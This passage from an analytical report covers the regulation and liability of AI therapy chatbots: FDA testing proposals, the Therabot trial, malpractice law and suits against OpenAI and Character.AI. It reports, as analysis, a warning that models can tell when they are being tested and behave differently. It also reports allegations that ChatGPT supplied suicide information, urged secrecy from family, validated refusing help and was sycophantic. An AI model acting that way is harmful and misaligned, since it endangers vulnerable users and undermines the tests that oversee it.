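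Adding "talk to your doctor" to a chatbot's directive answer does not make it less directive. Outputs for patients may rank as higher risk than outputs for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also assess whole conversations, because one that starts by giving information can drift into telling the user what to do.

Suppose the adult in Illinois who has a plan to end their life is using a prescribed therapy chatbot. The consequences of a wrong output are severe whatever the chatbot does. The paper's other examples suggest where each response would fall on the first axis:

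| What the chatbot does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Listens and asks about the plan | Non-directive, until it starts to advise |
| Urges the user to call 988 or go to an emergency room | Directs an action |
| Alerts a relative after a clinician approves | Acts under supervision |
| Alerts a relative or emergency services by itself | Acts alone |

A company may have to provide more evidence if its chatbot does more to get help for a user. On its own, the grid would give companies a reason to build chatbots that only listen. The FDA's proposed tests would counter that incentive, because a chatbot that fails to escalate would do badly on them.

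### Testing a chatbot like a clinician

The tests follow how medicine assesses doctors. Doctors pass exams, practise under supervision and face further checks during their careers, but they aren't examined on every case they might meet. At the 2025 meeting, the psychologist Patricia Arean had suggested credentialing chatbots in much the same way.

Under the FDA's version, the maker would first run large numbers of automated tests on the finished product, not just on the underlying model. Innolitics lists ten things to test, covering safety, clinical skill, reliability across users and situations, and the use of tools. Two of them bear directly on a crisis:

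- **Recognition and escalation.** Testers would measure how long the chatbot takes to escalate as a conversation gets worse, and whether it reassures the user too readily. Escalating too often would count as a failure too.
- **Staying within scope.** Testers would try to manipulate the chatbot emotionally or lead it off course over many turns. Refusing too much would also count against it.

A chatbot that gives every sad user a crisis number and then ends the conversation could fail both tests. Most of the state crisis-protocol laws require little beyond a referral, but these tests would cover what happens after it, if the FDA ever adopts them. Someone still has to decide what the right response is, and clinicians have not settled that for a user who refuses help. The FDA suggests judging answers with no single correct version against a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician in practice".

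Joyce Ho, a computer scientist on the committee, warned that language models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. A model might therefore escalate less carefully with a patient than in a test, which is a reason to check real conversations as well.

The second stage, *clinical confirmation*, has five possible forms. In rising order of rigour, the maker could:

1. test the chatbot on past patients' messages
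2. run it silently alongside real care, with its answers hidden
3. have trained actors play patients
4. have clinicians judge how it handled real cases
5. run a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

The FDA says a prospective study may not always be necessary. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three classes. A developer therefore cannot tell from the paper whether a therapy chatbot would need a trial.

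### Foundation models and monitoring

Most therapy chatbots would run on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Google. The FDA proposes a voluntary, confidential file in which that company describes its model's training data, known failures in health care and safeguards, and commits to giving notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file with permission. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

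Telling device makers about model updates could prevent the accident Liran described. But the FDA acknowledges that model companies have "limited incentive to disclose". Device makers are probably a small part of these companies' business, and a written list of a model's failures in health care could hurt the companies in a lawsuit.

After launch, makers might repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for this monitoring.

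The main disagreement is over whether a chatbot should go through a clinical trial before it is sold. Innolitics argues that a trial examines one version of a product that will soon change, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen had argued the opposite at the 2025 hearing, saying that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that keep changing, and she wanted randomised trials before sale.

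There is also disagreement about which products the rules should cover. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the FDA to keep to the statutory definition of a device. Zuckerman thought it was a mistake to distinguish wellness tools from devices, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

Abrams and Zuckerman have the stronger case on basic safety tests of crisis behaviour. Developers can test escalation with actors and simulated patients at modest cost before anyone is at risk. Innolitics is more persuasive about rare harms, which even a large trial would probably miss, as the arithmetic above shows.

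### Therabot with and without its staff

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot shows how much safety can depend on people. Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth published the Therabot trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks of Therabot (106 people) or a waiting list (104).

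Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 points after eight weeks. The widely quoted 51% reduction in depression symptoms compares Therabot's users only with their own starting point, so it includes improvement that would have happened anyway. The difference between the groups, about 3.5 points, is still large for an app, but some of it may come from the attention and hope that a waiting list does not provide.

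Jacobson described Therabot's safety arrangements to the FDA's committee. A classifier screened for signs of crisis and offered the user ways to get help. Staff also read every message in near real time, assessed risk and stepped in when necessary. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate messages from Therabot.

At those rates, 100,000 similar patients using Therabot for as long would need about 14,000 safety contacts and 12,000 corrections. Reading all their messages would take even more work. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average, so 100,000 patients would produce about 600,000 hours of conversation. If staff read four times as fast as patients chat, they would need 150,000 hours, or roughly 940 people working full time for a month.

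A commercial product would therefore probably rely on its classifier instead of having people read every message, and the trial's results would then no longer describe it. The count of 15 contacts does not show how many of those cases the classifier would have caught alone, and a classifier designed to detect users in danger may miss bad advice from the chatbot. An unsupervised Therabot might be nearly as safe or much less safe. Dorsey's second stage, a trial without the supervising clinician, would test this, although for ethical reasons someone would still have to be ready to intervene.

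Limbic's Unpacked keeps some of this supervision at lower cost. Automated checks screen each patient message and draft reply, and the clinician receives alerts instead of reading everything. Whether this protects patients as well as Therabot's staff did depends on what the checks miss.

### Why Woebot closed

Woebot was one of the most cautiously designed therapy chatbots. People wrote its replies in advance, so it could not generate dangerous advice on the spot, and its maker sought FDA authorisation for a version to treat postpartum depression. About 1.5 million people had used the app when the company shut it down on 30 June 2025.

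Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the closure was largely due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said the agency had not worked out how to regulate the large language models the company wanted to use next. Darcy may have preferred to blame the regulator rather than the market, where Woebot's scripted conversations were competing with free assistants that could discuss anything. But other small developers described similar problems to the FDA's committee. Grace Chang, whose company Kintsugi screened for depression by analysing people's voices, complained of long reviews and uncertainty about whether anyone would pay for the product afterwards.

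Woebot's closure alone does not show that the FDA asks for too much. If a treatment for depression cannot pass a good trial, patients lose little when it disappears. The problem, as with the AI therapy bans, is that users could turn to ChatGPT or a companion chatbot instead.

Ash's maker instead offers it as a wellness product. Its representative, Derrick Hull, told the committee that generative wellness products could remain low risk under existing policy and should not face overly prescriptive new rules. Ash tells users that it cannot diagnose them, and its maker did not need a trial to launch it. Compared with Woebot's experience, this gives small companies a strong reason to avoid claims that would bring their products under FDA review.

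## Malpractice: the duties of clinicians who use or recommend chatbots

FDA-authorised apps such as Rejoyn leave a crisis to the patient's clinician. If the clinician handles it badly, the patient or the family can sue for malpractice, which is negligence in professional work. They must prove four things:

1. **A professional relationship.** The clinician had accepted the person as a patient and therefore owed them a duty of care.
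2. **Breach.** The clinician fell below the *standard of care*, the conduct that the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the same situation.
3. **Causation.** The breach led to the harm, closely enough for the law to hold the clinician responsible.
4. **Harm.** The patient suffered an injury or died.

### When a patient dies by suicide

California's courts first held hospitals and psychiatrists liable for suicides on psychiatric wards, where staff knew of the danger and controlled the patient's surroundings. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal accepted that a psychiatrist can also be liable for the suicide of a patient who lives at home. The psychiatrist had written in his notes that his patient was disposed to suicide. Her parents lost because they sued too late, but the court said their allegations described malpractice. It did not specify which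 precautions a psychiatrist should take, leaving that to be decided at trial with expert testimony.

Florida took much longer to reach the same position. Stein (2016), in *Outpatient Psychiatric Treatment*, explains that a Florida appeals court ruled out such claims in 2001 because it considered an outpatient's suicide generally unforeseeable. The state's supreme court rejected that rule in 2016, in a case about a woman who had told her psychiatrist that she had stopped taking an antidepressant. Her husband presented evidence that stopping the drug abruptly raises the risk of suicide. The court held that the psychiatrist's duty covered outpatients and that a jury should consider foreseeability when deciding causation.

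Stein expected the Florida decision to make some psychiatrists turn away suicidal outpatients and others hospitalise more people against their will. Therapists who offer chatbots face a similar temptation to withhold them from the patients most at risk. Withholding a chatbot may be right for some patients, but fear of a lawsuit is a poor basis for deciding which ones.

### Threats to other people

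A therapist may also owe a duty to people who are not patients. In 1969 a patient at a University of California hospital told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, according to her parents' complaint. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and the patient killed her two months later.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists could be liable for failing to protect a patient's intended victim. Once a therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person. That could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

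The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that therapists need only exercise ordinary professional skill and that occasional unnecessary warnings are "a reasonable price to pay" for saving lives. The therapists in this case had predicted the violence.

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit therapists to disclose a threat, and four that have recognised neither. The duties also differ, as the table shows. The table draws on FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* and two state supreme court decisions, *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (Washington, 2016) and *Thapar v. Zezulka* (Texas, 1999).

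| State | What a therapist owes to people whom a patient may attack |
|---|---|
| California | Protection if the patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim; reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police are enough |
| Washington | Reasonable care to protect any foreseeable victim, including one the patient never named |
| Texas | No duty to warn; the therapist may tell the police or medical staff, but confidentiality law forbids telling the victim |

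California has not extended the duty to warn to cover suicide risk. In *Bellah*, the California Court of Appeal held that a psychiatrist did not have to tell a patient's parents about her suicidal tendencies, because patients who expect such disclosures may avoid treatment or hide their thoughts. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which can alert a friend with the user's advance permission, therefore does something that California does not require of a psychiatrist treating an outpatient.

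### Why a chatbot cannot commit malpractice

A chatbot is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Its maker can be sued, but the company holds no therapist's licence, and courts have not recognised a professional relationship between such a company and its users. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* points out that chatbot use lacks the usual signs of treatment, such as an appointment, a fee for care and a visit to a clinic or telehealth portal. A user can get homework help and talk about despair on the same screen for the same subscription.

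The closest precedent is probably the California Supreme Court's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a 24-year-old man who had died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. They wanted the court to require all counsellors, licensed or not, to refer suicidal people to professionals. The court refused, for reasons that a chatbot developer could repeat:

- The parents' experts had described vague standards that no organised body of counsellors had adopted.
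- Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined the man in his last weeks, so the pastors' connection to his death was tenuous.
- A broad duty could discourage counselling, and people might avoid help for fear of being committed to a hospital.

*Nally* would protect OpenAI less well than it protected the church. The California Supreme Court was reluctant to burden voluntary, noncommercial help, whereas OpenAI runs a business and decides in advance how its product replies. The case also concerned a failure to refer someone, so it would do little to protect a company whose chatbot had encouraged a suicide, the kind of allegation that leads to defect claims.

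A company that poses as a professional might be held to a professional's standard of care. In 1926 New York's highest court held a chiropractor with no medical licence to the standard of people who treat patients lawfully. By the same reasoning, a court might compare the conduct of Character.AI's "Emilie", who claimed to be a psychiatrist, with what a competent psychiatrist would have done. The claim would be for ordinary negligence, but the trial would resemble a malpractice trial. The argument would not work against ChatGPT, because it does not claim to be a therapist.

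### Proposals for a professional duty

One proposal is to hold any AI that acts as a therapist to a therapist's standard, whatever its maker calls it, because patients may rely on it as they would on a therapist. According to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, participants in the Therabot trial reported a bond with the chatbot similar to that with a human therapist. Utah's safety-policy defence and the FDA's discussion paper already use human clinicians as a benchmark.

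Lior proposes a narrower duty modelled on *Tarasoff*. OpenAI suspended a user's account in June 2025 over worrying conversations but decided the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling the police. The user carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia the following February. The complaint in a suicide case against Google alleges that the company's systems flagged the man's account 38 times in five weeks and that no one restricted it. Under Lior's proposal, a company with such warnings might have to restrict the account, alert the authorities or notify an emergency contact.

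Other scholars would make technology companies *information fiduciaries*, with a duty to handle users' information loyally. That could stop a companion chatbot's maker from using someone's admission that they are lonely to keep them talking. The duty would give less guidance about suicide, because loyalty to a user who begs the company to tell nobody could mean either keeping the secret or disclosing it.

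The main objection to all these duties is again that there is no agreed clinical standard for what should happen after someone refuses help. A court would have to compare the software with a therapist who knows the patient, can hear their voice and can arrange to see them the next day. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that liability could make chatbots worsen users' distress and discourage users from disclosing it. A company that feared liability would probably have its chatbot give a referral and nothing more.

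The *Tarasoff* court's tolerance for unnecessary warnings also wouldn't work at ChatGPT's scale. It made sense for a therapist with a few dozen patients. In the earlier example, ChatGPT's classifier would wrongly flag about 9 million people a week, and warning somebody about each of them would be intolerable.

Lior's duty avoids much of this problem if it begins only after a human reviewer has judged the danger to be serious. The company would then be in roughly the position of the therapists in *Tarasoff*, who knew of the danger and did too little. But it could escape the duty by not employing reviewers. Lior acknowledges this incentive and expects courts to reject deliberate blindness. That seems right for a company that switches off its monitoring, but it is less clear how a court would treat a company that never built any.

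### A plan disclosed at night

Suppose a clinic licenses a chatbot that helps patients practise exercises between sessions, and a therapist there recommends it to a patient with depression. Staff can read the conversations on a dashboard. At 11.40 one night, the patient tells the chatbot that she has a plan to end her life. It gives her a crisis line number, she says she won't call, and it goes back to the exercise. The dashboard shows a red flag, but nobody opens the dashboard until 8.30 the next morning. By then she has attempted suicide and has a lasting injury.

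**The therapist** had a professional relationship with her, and the harm is plain, so the dispute would be about breach and causation. A therapist has no duty to wake up for a voicemail left at midnight. But a chatbot replies, unlike voicemail, and a patient whose therapist recommended it may reasonably think that writing to it is a way of telling the therapist.

Much therefore depends on what the therapist told the patient beforehand. Proper consent would cover who reads the messages and when, what the chatbot does in a crisis, and whom to call at night instead. The therapist should also have tried the chatbot and learned that it drops the subject after a refusal. Even full consent would not excuse recommending the chatbot to a patient who had been in crisis the week before, if a competent therapist would have thought it unsuitable for her.

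A clinic is normally responsible for its employees' negligence and can also be negligent itself. If the product could page an on-call clinician and the clinic left that feature off to save money, the plaintiff's lawyer would raise that first. If the therapist was a trainee, the supervisor's approval of the tool would matter too. Courts have had few chances to decide how to divide the blame. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, told the trade publication BHB that it is very uncertain how liability would be split between the user of an AI tool and the organisation that deployed it.

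The patient must still prove causation. If she was injured at six in the morning, an alert at 11.40 the night before would have given the clinic more than six hours to reach her. If she was injured ten minutes after her message, the unread dashboard probably made no difference, and she would have to argue instead that the therapist should never have recommended the chatbot.

**The developer** owes the clinic whatever it promised in their contract, and the patient could sue it for negligence or a product defect, though not for malpractice. It might defend itself with the *learned intermediary doctrine*, under which the maker of a prescription drug or device can usually satisfy its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing clinician. A developer that had told the clinic in writing that nobody monitors messages overnight would argue that the therapist was responsible for telling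 the patient.

The learned intermediary defence fits a prescription chatbot best. It is weaker for an app that anyone can download, because patients can get it without a clinician. In 1999, New Jersey's supreme court made an exception to the defence for a contraceptive that its maker had advertised directly to patients. That reasoning could also apply to chatbots, which communicate with patients constantly. The defence covers only warnings, so it would not protect a maker whose chatbot failed to send an alert.

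#### If the clinic is in Illinois

This arrangement may violate Illinois's ban on therapeutic communication between AI and a professional's clients. The patient could not sue under the Act, but she could use the violation in her malpractice case. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. Illinois courts instead treat such a violation as evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

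Licensing laws do not always work this way. In the 1926 case, New York's court refused to treat the missing licence as evidence of negligence, because lacking a licence did not show that the treatment was careless. The state's legislature later changed that rule for people who practise medicine without a licence. Illinois's ban concerns how a licensed therapist treats patients, so the patient would have a better argument than the one that failed in New York. She would still have to show that the violation caused her injury.

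#### If she threatens someone else

Suppose instead that the patient writes that she is going to kill her former husband. In Texas the therapist would have no duty to warn him. In California the duty depends on whether she has communicated the threat "to the psychotherapist". A California appeals court ruled in 2004 that a threat could count when the patient's father had relayed it to the therapist. It is less clear whether a message counts while it sits in a log the therapist hasn't read. Once the therapist reads it at 8.30, the duty clearly applies.

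### What professional bodies advise

Expert witnesses can cite professional guidance when they describe the standard of care. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) tells psychologists to put patients' safety first, protect their privacy and remain competent in the tools they use. The Australian Psychological Society says psychologists remain fully responsible for their services, including anything that technology produces, which would mean a therapist cannot blame a chatbot for a bad reply to a patient.

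The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) covers general-purpose assistants and wellness apps. It attributes their use partly to loneliness, a shortage of providers and insurance that many clinicians don't accept. In 2026 a work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy issued guidance that it labelled as neither APA policy nor a practice guideline. In a malpractice case, a defence lawyer would cite that label to argue that the guidance doesn't set the standard of care.

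General principles can help a patient show that her therapist should have understood the tool, but they are much less help in showing how quickly a clinic must read an overnight alert. Until professional bodies set a time limit, clinics will have to guess at one, and each side in a lawsuit will hire an expert to propose one.

### What insurance covers

Malpractice insurance usually covers claims about a clinician's professional services. Choosing a chatbot for a patient and supervising its use probably qualify, depending on the policy's wording. Many policies exclude deliberately illegal acts, so an Illinois therapist who knowingly broke the state's AI rules might have to personally pay for their defence and any damages.

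Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. These policies cover businesses against injury claims and are separate from malpractice insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies including errors-and-omissions insurance, which software companies buy to cover claims that their work was faulty. A chatbot's developer may therefore have no insurance for its own mistakes, even if a clinic is insured for a therapist's mistake.

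OpenAI could pay a large judgment without insurance, so an insurance exclusion would give it more reason to prevent harm. A start-up might go bankrupt, leaving the patient to collect from the clinic. The availability of insurance can also affect whether a duty exists, since it was one of the factors the California Supreme Court considered in *Nally*.

### From the courtroom to the contract

Few developers will change a chatbot because one therapist might be sued. They will change it if clinics refuse to buy it, and a clinic that has worked through the example above knows what to ask for:

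- **Alerts** that reach an on-call person, with a backup if that person does not respond
- **Dashboards** that put urgent messages first and show the patient's own words
- **Audit logs** that record what the patient wrote, how the chatbot replied and when staff saw it
- **Indemnities**, in which the developer promises to cover the clinic's losses from the developer's mistakes

Malpractice law gives a cautious clinic a reason to prefer a product with live alerts, such as Limbic's Unpacked, to one without them, such as Rejoyn. A clinic also has time to act on the alerts. In the earlier example of a clinic with 1,000 clients, reviewing the 55 or so flags would take about nine hours at ten minutes each.

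However, a dashboard also creates evidence, and a clinic that ignores a warning looks worse in court than one that never received one. Some clinics will therefore prefer a product that keeps no log, or tell patients that nobody reads their messages. Whether this protects them depends on what competent clinics normally do. If most of those clinics come to monitor their chatbots, an expert can testify that choosing not to monitor was itself a breach of duty.

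Indemnities may be worth less than they appear, because software companies often cap them at about a year's fees. If a clinic pays $20,000 a year and loses a $2 million case, the capped indemnity would cover 1% of the judgment. An alert that works is worth much more to both the clinic and the patient.

### The patient's own chatbot

None of these contracts covers the chatbots that most patients use. In an April 2026 survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 77% said their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. The clinic did not buy those chatbots, cannot change their settings and receives no alerts from them.

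Psychiatric Times (2025) reports that Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, told his therapist he was not having suicidal thoughts while he was discussing them at length with ChatGPT. In a malpractice case, a court could examine what the therapist asked and did, but it could not hold OpenAI liable. Frances and Pierre (2026) report that the suits against OpenAI and Character.AI instead allege negligence and product liability, among other claims.

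Malpractice law may still change what therapists ask patients. Now that most psychologists know of patients who use chatbots, an expert could plausibly testify that a competent therapist asks suicidal patients whether they use one. A therapist who learns that a patient confides in ChatGPT every night can discuss it in sessions, include it in the patient's safety plan and suggest adding a trusted contact. But the therapist won't receive an alert unless the patient has chosen the therapist as that contact.

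## Product liability: suits against the developers

A family that cannot sue OpenAI for malpractice can still sue it for selling a defective product. The family does not have to show that the company had a professional relationship with the user, held a licence or made medical claims, so product liability can apply to general-purpose assistants, which licensing and device law mostly do not cover. The family of the adult in Illinois could also sue outside the state, in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, as families from Canada and Lebanon have done.

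### Defects, warnings and negligence

A *design defect* is a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous. California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff can win under either. The state supreme court set out both in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

- Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way.
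- Under the *risk-utility test*, it is defective if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The jury considers how likely and how serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what new problems it would have caused.

California's risk-utility test favours plaintiffs because once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable safer design existed.

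The consumer-expectation test applies only when people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Jurors need no expert to decide that a chatbot should not encourage suicide. They would find it much harder to decide how often a chatbot should ask about a user's safety after the user has declined help, so courts would probably apply the risk-utility test to that question.

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger that it knew about or could have discovered. Negligence is a separate claim about the company's conduct, such as whether it tested the product long enough. Plaintiffs usually make all these claims at once.

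### Weighing one safeguard

The parents of Adam Raine, the sixteen-year-old who had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT, asked a court to make OpenAI end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide methods. A broader version of this safeguard would end any conversation after the fifth message that a classifier marks as suicidal. The following numbers are all invented, but they show how a risk-utility comparison works:

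1. The rule ends 100,000 conversations a year. In 20,000 of them the user is writing fiction or worrying about somebody else, and loses only a useful conversation.
2. The other 80,000 users are at risk. Without the rule, the chatbot would give 1,000 of them a dangerous reply, and 20 would die as a result.
3. The rule prevents 16 of those 20 deaths.
4. Some of the 80,000 die because the chatbot cut them off, when they would have lived if the conversation had continued.

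The result depends on the size of the fourth group.

| Design | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the conversation; 1 in 10,000 dies from being cut off | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| The same; 2 in 10,000 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| The same; 3 in 10,000 | 16 | 24 | −8 |
| Keep talking, but block dangerous replies with a second filter; 1 in 100,000 dies from a wrongly blocked reply | 12 | 0.8 | 11.2 |

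Nobody has measured how many people come to harm when a chatbot ends a conversation, and the differences in the table are too small for any affordable trial to detect. The last row matters most in court, because a plaintiff can choose which safer design to propose. A filter that blocks dangerous information but lets the conversation continue is much easier to defend than a hard stop, and it appears feasible. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines alleged in their complaint that OpenAI already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material and had chosen not to do the same for self-harm.

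Juries will find this comparison less clear, because they will see the family of the person the chatbot harmed but none of the people it talked through a bad night.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in Florida after months of conversations with characters on the app. Her lawyers call the case the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company. Her claims included product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

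The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas that its characters expressed.

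Conway also said that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, summarises this as a finding that the outputs "are not protected speech". That overstates the ruling, because the defendants could have raised the point again with more evidence.

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Families suing the same companies in other states did the same. They did not publish the terms. No jury considered whether Character.AI was defective, and Conway's ruling does not bind other courts.

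### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims: design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence; unfair competition; wrongful death; and a *survival action*, which pursues the claims that Adam could have brought himself. (*Strict liability* means that a company can be liable for a defect even if it was careful.)

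The complaint alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant over several months, gave him information about suicide methods, and discouraged him from letting his family see how much danger he was in. It blames design features such as a memory of personal details and a habit of agreeing with users. It also describes two changes to OpenAI's written rules:

- ChatGPT had originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told the model to help users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation".
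- In February 2025 OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

Written rules are easier to present to a jury than what a model learned in training. But the first change is not obviously reckless, because a flat refusal can also leave a suicidal person isolated. The family has a stronger case over the information that ChatGPT allegedly supplied, since nobody argues that it benefits a suicidal teenager.

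OpenAI responded to the suit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also argued that he had misused the product. That defence is weak in California, where makers must allow for foreseeable misuse.

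The 100 referrals show that a defect claim can go beyond the crisis-protocol laws. If both sides are right about the conversations, ChatGPT repeatedly did the minimum that New York's law requires but also gave dangerous replies, and a jury could still find the product defective.

*Raine* has not reached trial. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with 11 other suits so that one court could manage them. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also halted the cases, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a new judge took over.

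### The suits that followed

Seven of those suits were filed in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that they involve six adults and one teenager, four of whom died by suicide, and that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Some of the surviving plaintiffs say ChatGPT fed their delusions.

The group has grown quickly. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, counted about two dozen suits in July and reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins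 San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

One of the newer complaints concerns how a chatbot responds when a user turns down a referral. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025. Her mother Kristie Carrier's *Complaint* (2026) says that ChatGPT responded appropriately when Alice mentioned suicide in early 2024, suggesting a helpline, therapy and a safety plan. It alleges that after OpenAI updated the model, ChatGPT agreed with Alice when she said she did not want to call a crisis line, and told her that such lines could feel dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI never alerted her family or a crisis service.

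If the Carrier transcripts show what the complaint alleges, they are useful evidence of a safer design, because an earlier version of the same product handled the subject better. OpenAI could reply that one good answer in 2024 does not show how the older model would have responded during months of intimate conversation.

State governments have brought a different kind of case. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. A state bringing such a claim does not generally have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. However, OpenAI could address part of the complaint by promising less about safety, without changing how ChatGPT responds to people in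 crisis.

### The two Soelberg cases

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her. Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court later the same month.

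OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case because the first, in state court, covered the same ground. A federal court can do this only in exceptional circumstances. On 13 April 2026 Seeborg refused, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). He allowed both suits to proceed but did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused either death.

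Seeborg's reasons may still matter later. He said that a design that leads a deluded user to harm others is not necessarily the same as one that leads him to harm himself, and that a company may know of one risk without knowing of the other. OpenAI has published its estimate of suicidal users, so it can hardly deny knowing about that danger now. A plaintiff would have to prove separately what the company knew in mid-2025 about delusions and violence.

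### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, which courts have traditionally taken to mean physical goods. The best precedent for developers is a 1991 federal appeal involving readers who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. A developer can also argue that a chatbot is a service, since the company runs it on its own computers and keeps changing it.

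Plaintiffs can also cite the same 1991 decision. It distinguished the encyclopedia from aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to work as intended might be a product too. ChatGPT expresses ideas, but it is also a mass-produced system with a memory, a classifier and settings that its maker chose. Conway's separation of design from ideas in *Garcia* is sensible, but it will be hard to apply when the alleged defect is a tendency to agree with suicidal users, because that tendency results from training but appears only in words.

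Whether a chatbot is legally a product matters less than the amount of argument about it suggests. If the court rules that it is not, the families suing OpenAI would lose the favourable burden of proof in California's risk-utility test, but not their whole case. In California's coordinated suits over social media, the judge ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not products but allowed the negligence claims to continue. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in California and New Mexico state courts in March 2026 found social media companies liable for harm to minors.

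### Is its output protected speech?

The First Amendment protects books, films and video games, including dark ones. In 1988 a California appeals court dismissed a suit by parents who blamed a rock singer's recordings for their son's suicide. Developers argue that a chatbot's words deserve the same protection, partly because users have a right to receive them. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. Broad liability could harm users as well as companies, because a developer that could be liable for any grim conversation might stop its chatbot from discussing grief, or suicide in literature.

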